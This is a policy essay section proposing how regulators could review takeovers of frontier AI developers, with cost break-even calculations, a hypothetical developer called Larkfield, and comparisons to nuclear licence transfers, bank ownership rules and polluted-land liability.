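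Delay can also do harm. A struggling developer may lose its security staff while it waits, and a small one may be safer once the buyer owns it. If Larkfield had a 1% chance each month of having its weights stolen, and the buyer's security would cut that to 0.2%, a three-month delay would add about 2.4 percentage points to the risk of theft. Slower sales could discourage investors from backing new developers. *The New Urgency of Merger Review in the AI Era* (2026), by the App Association, a trade group for app makers, puts acquisitions at over 90% of investors' exits from start-ups.

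A regulator could let the deal close and delay only the integration. When the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought the cancer-test maker Grail in August 2021 without waiting for the European Commission, the Commission ordered it to run Grail separately under an independent manager. A similar order would let Larkfield's shareholders be paid while the checkpoint stayed on its own network. But the regulator would need jurisdiction over the deal. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the Commission had no authority to review Illumina's purchase, and the Commission withdrew its orders and a €432 million fine.

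### A break-even calculation

The premises can be combined into a rough test. An assessment is worth its cost if

*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *H* > *D* + *F*

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the new owner would seriously weaken safety, *p*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that the assessor would find this out, and *p*<sub>3</sub> is the chance that the regulator's response would prevent it. *H* is the expected harm if nobody prevents it, *D* is the cost of delay and *F* is the assessor's fee.

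If the three chances are 20%, 50% and 60%, which are invented figures, their product is 6%. On the earlier assumptions about Larkfield's earnings, delaying the closing by one month costs about $9.8 million. A $600,000 fee brings the total to about $10.4 million, so the assessment pays for itself only if the expected harm exceeds about $173 million ($10.4 million divided by 6%).

If the assessor works during a waiting period that merger law already imposes, the assessment adds no delay and the break-even figure falls to $10 million. False alarms would raise that figure. If the regulator held up one in ten of the harmless deals for three months, at a cost of $26 million each, the average cost per deal would rise by about $2.1 million and the break-even figure would rise to $45 million.

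Nobody has measured these probabilities for real deals, but the calculation shows that timing matters far more than the assessor's fee. It also shows that a regulator's poor judgement could cost more than the whole assessment.

### Deals that avoid the trigger

Companies already design deals around merger law. Vaithyanathan notes that advisory firms increasingly describe deal structure as a main tool for managing the risk of a review. The law firm Freshfields says something similar about AI deals, but adds that competition authorities are paying more attention to important transactions whatever their form. A safety rule that covered only share purchases would probably push companies towards licence-and-hire deals.

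The rule could instead depend on what the deal changes. It might apply when a new person or company gains the power to direct releases, obtains a copy of unreleased weights, or hires more than, say, a third of the developer's safety staff within three months. The last test would cover Microsoft's deal with Inflection. It would also cover a competitor that had only made better job offers, so the rule would need an exception for hiring without any agreement between the companies.

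Lawmakers also have to decide which developers to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, which would exempt small companies. But a struggling developer that had cut its spending to $400 million could still own a dangerous model from the year before. A safer rule for takeovers would cover a company that had met the threshold in any of the past three years, or that owned a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

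Making the trigger depend on a bad test result would be a mistake, because it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties in their models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn.

### Secrets and political pressure

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the audit and data-sharing rules in a federal AI bill could put trade secrets at risk. The methods described earlier, such as clean rooms and a full report that only the regulator reads, reduce this risk but don't remove it. Takeovers also create a risk of insider trading that routine audits mostly avoid. If either company is listed, news that the deal may be delayed would move its share price, so the assessor and her team would need the same trading restrictions as the companies' lawyers.

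Political misuse is a more serious worry, because companies in the middle of a deal are easy to pressure. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, objected that the government was taking control of newsroom decisions. The commission could accept such promises because its legal test, the "public interest", is very broad.

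The US government has already acted abruptly against an AI developer. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the June order against Anthropic as an unprecedented use of export-control law. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, called the order a de facto licensing regime and concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework. The lack of a specific law therefore doesn't prevent political intervention, and a statute that allowed intervention only on narrow grounds might restrain it.

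Two draft federal laws contain limits that a takeover rule could copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would expire after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final. The developer could request a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

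Both drafts would also bar other federal bodies from using similar powers. Unless Congress wrote an exception, this could stop a takeover regulator from restricting a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Even a narrow statute's effect depends on who runs the agency that enforces it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points to the American process for deciding which financial companies need extra supervision because their failure could damage the financial system. The government tightened that process in 2023 and proposed partly reversing the change in 2026. A safety rule for takeovers could be just as unstable, with strict reviews under one administration and none under the next.

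### Nuclear plants, banks and polluted land

American law already makes the buyers of nuclear plants wait. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may transfer a plant's licence, "directly or indirectly", without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission checks whether the new owner has the technical ability and the money to run the plant and eventually dismantle it, and whether a foreign company would control it.

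The word "indirectly" extends the rule to a change in the parent company, even if the licence stays with the same subsidiary. The energy company Exelon had to apply to the NRC to split off its power plants into a separate company, although there was no outside buyer. It applied in February 2021 and received approval that November. A rule worded this way would cover a recapitalisation like OpenAI's.

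The nuclear model also shows the limits of a consent power. The last reactor at the Indian Point plant was due to shut down in April 2021. In November 2020 the NRC approved the plant's sale to Holtec, a company that dismantles reactors, without first ruling on New York's request for a hearing about Holtec's finances. New York sued and later reached a settlement that required Holtec to keep at least $400 million in the clean-up fund for ten years.

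To apply the nuclear model to AI, Congress would have to create either a licence for frontier developers or a separate power over the transfer. The NRC already knows a nuclear plant's site and can withdraw permission because the operator needs a licence to run it. Frontier developers don't need a licence to train a model in the United States.

Bank regulators focus on the buyer. Anyone who wants control of an American bank must generally notify its federal regulator 60 days beforehand, and the regulator can extend this to up to 180 days. It can refuse a buyer because of its finances, competence, experience or integrity. If the regulator doesn't object in time, the deal can go ahead, so an understaffed agency can't block deals by doing nothing.

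The bank rule applies when an investor would hold at least 25% of the votes, and regulators often presume control at 10%. The EU has a similar system, with a first threshold of 10% and a review of 60 working days. A 10% threshold for AI developers would cover large minority investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI, which merger authorities found difficult to bring under their rules. It would also cover investment funds with no interest in running the company. American bank regulators deal with the same problem by letting some investors avoid a full review if they promise to stay passive.

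Regulators supervise banks constantly, so when a buyer appears, they already have years of inspection reports and a fixed minimum against which to measure the bank's capital. An AI regulator would have neither unless routine audits came first.

The third model uses liability instead of permission. A 1980 American law can make the current owner of polluted land pay to clean it up, even if someone else caused the pollution. In 2002 Congress protected buyers who make "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. For these inquiries, an environmental professional visits the site, interviews people who know it and searches old records. Most of this work must be done within the 180 days before the sale closes. The inquiry usually costs a few thousand dollars and doesn't have to include soil samples.

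A buyer keeps this protection only if it takes proper care of the site after the purchase. A company called Ashley II bought part of a former fertiliser site in Charleston, South Carolina, and made the required inquiries. In 2013 an appeals court held it liable anyway, partly because it had been slow to clean out and fill some old sumps.

A version for AI could protect a buyer from claims over an earlier leak of the weights if the buyer commissioned an independent assessment and repaired the faults the assessor found. It should not cover claims over the buyer's own later use of the model. The protection would motivate only buyers who would otherwise risk liability. A buyer of polluted land faces a large bill from the government, but the buyer of an AI developer may face little risk from old harms, especially if it buys only the assets. Lawmakers would have to make buyers liable for those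 harms before they could offer relief.

### Four possible designs

| | Notification only | Assessment with a published finding | Approval with conditions | Voluntary assessment with legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Any change of control | Change of control of a large developer | Change of control, large minority stakes and transfers of unreleased weights | The buyer's choice |
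| **Assessor** | None | Independent, chosen by the regulator | Independent, reporting to a regulator that decides | Independent, chosen by the buyer from an approved list |
| **Power over the deal** | Fine for not filing | Deal waits for the finding, then may close | Regulator can delay, attach conditions or refuse | None, but a buyer that skips it stays liable |
| **Cost** | A few days of legal work | $300,000–$600,000, plus up to a month's delay | The same, plus permanent staff, monitoring and possibly months of delay | $300,000–$600,000, plus claims that victims can no longer bring |
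| **Closest example** | New York's disclosure rule | California's impact reports on hospital sales, without the approval power | Nuclear licence transfers and bank ownership | Inquiries before land purchases |
| **Main weakness** | Nobody examines safety | A determined buyer can ignore the finding | Most open to political misuse | Careless buyers can skip it |

The costs are rough and use the earlier estimates for the lowest level of assurance.

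Notification is easy, but New York's version has little value for safety because the developer can file on the day of the transfer. Requiring the developer to file 60 days before closing, and to include the buyer's plans for access to weights, would be a small change that made notification much more useful. A regulator could then decide before the deal closed whether to use its existing powers.

A published finding can influence a deal through customers, investors and staff, and would have the most effect on a buyer with a reputation to protect. But the most important findings may be the least suitable for publication. From a report that an untested checkpoint may be good at cyberattacks, for example, thieves could learn which file to steal. The public version might have to say only that the assessor had recommended keeping some systems separate for a time. OpenAI's proposal for model evaluations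 would require the developer to publish how it responded, and that requirement is worth copying.

Only approval with conditions could reliably have kept Larkfield's checkpoint on a separate network. This design also most needs fixed grounds, deadlines and a right to go to court. A narrower version would let the regulator temporarily restrict access to weights and protect safety work, but not block the sale. That would remove much of the political leverage, and it would fail only if no condition could make the buyer safe.

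Legal protection appeals to companies because it gives them something in return for being assessed, but people harmed by a leaked model might lose their best chance of compensation. OpenAI's blueprint itself opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms. The protection would also apply whatever standard the assessor used, so a buyer could obtain it with a shallow assessment unless the law set a minimum.

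Lawmakers could introduce these designs in stages. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at 50 older safeguards, in fields from sport to arms control, and found that almost all began as a single rule that others later built on. Lawmakers could require early notification first, to learn how many deals there are and what buyers plan, before giving a regulator power to delay deals.

### Making conditions last after closing

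A condition binds a buyer only if it is enforceable, such as through a regulator's order or a signed agreement with penalties. It should cover the buyer, its affiliates and any later owner. Otherwise the buyer could escape it by moving the model weights to a sister company or reselling the developer.

The easiest conditions to enforce are those the buyer must meet before it gets something it wants. At Larkfield, a monitor could hold part of the key that decrypts the checkpoint until the cyber tests were finished, which would give the buyer its own reason to finish them. Promises about later conduct are harder to enforce, because someone has to notice when the buyer breaks them.

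| Condition for Larkfield's buyer | How the monitor checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the checkpoint on a separate network, open to the original 40 people, until the full test results are in | Reads the access logs every week | Monitor withholds the key, and daily fines begin |
| Make the filters on the buyer's cloud service at least as effective as Larkfield's | Sends new harmful requests every month | Buyer suspends the service until it repairs the filters |
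| Keep at least 20 qualified people on safety work for a year | Checks the staff list and interviews a sample | Buyer pays outside testers to do the missing work |
| Give 30 days' notice before weakening the halting condition | Compares published rules with internal ones | The old condition stays in force |

The staffing condition should bind only the company, because employees must stay free to leave. The buyer might still fill the safety posts with people who know little about safety, so the monitor would need interviews as well as a staff list.

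A condition can also set a minimum amount of testing before a release. If it counted only hours, the buyer could meet it with superficial tests. Mehta proposes weighting each evaluator's hours by their independence and their access to the model. In his illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, while an hour with an ordinary customer's access counts as 0.2. Fully independent evaluators who spent 1,000 hours with customer access would be credited with 200 weighted hours. Mehta stresses that nobody has calibrated these weights yet.

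The regulator should choose the monitor and the buyer should pay, as with the assessor. The monitor needs a right to inspect records and systems without asking permission each time. California obtained regular meetings with OpenAI in 2025 but now alleges that the company is withholding details of its incidents. The strongest monitoring is in the nuclear industry, where the NRC permanently stations its own inspectors at operating plants. For a developer, a monitor who worked on site for the first six months and then visited monthly might be enough.

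The first months after a merger closes deserve the closest attention. In 2018 T-Mobile signed a security agreement with the US government so that it could merge with Sprint, and the merger closed in 2020. In 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and for reporting some incidents late. T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining the two companies' systems. The fine came years after the breach, and enforcement that slow would be much too late to protect model weights.

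Fines also have to exceed what the buyer gains. In the earlier example, dropping the filters and monitoring saves the buyer $3 million a month. If the buyer does this for three months with a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must be more than $18 million to make the breach unprofitable. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would fall far short if a court treated the breach as a single violation. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for breaking its audit and verification rules, $1 million per violation per day, would come to about $90 million over the same period.

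Regulators should penalise buyers for failing to report on their compliance, as well as for breaking the conditions of a deal. In October 2021 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined Facebook £50.5 million during its review of Facebook's purchase of the image library Giphy, mainly because the company had deliberately withheld reports on whether it was keeping the two businesses separate. Without a penalty like this, a buyer that had broken a condition would be better off sending no report than an honest one.

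Forcing the buyer to sell the developer is a poor last resort, because the buyer may keep copies of the weights and what its engineers have learned. For a serious breach, it would be more useful to suspend the model, remove the buyer's access to unreleased checkpoints and put an independent manager in charge of safety decisions. The original order would need to include these powers, because the regulator might have no legal basis for them after the deal closed.

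Conditions should also be temporary. A restriction on Larkfield's checkpoint would make little sense two years later, when freely available models could probably do the same things. Each condition could expire after a year unless the regulator showed that the danger remained, and the buyer could apply for an earlier release once tests found no danger.
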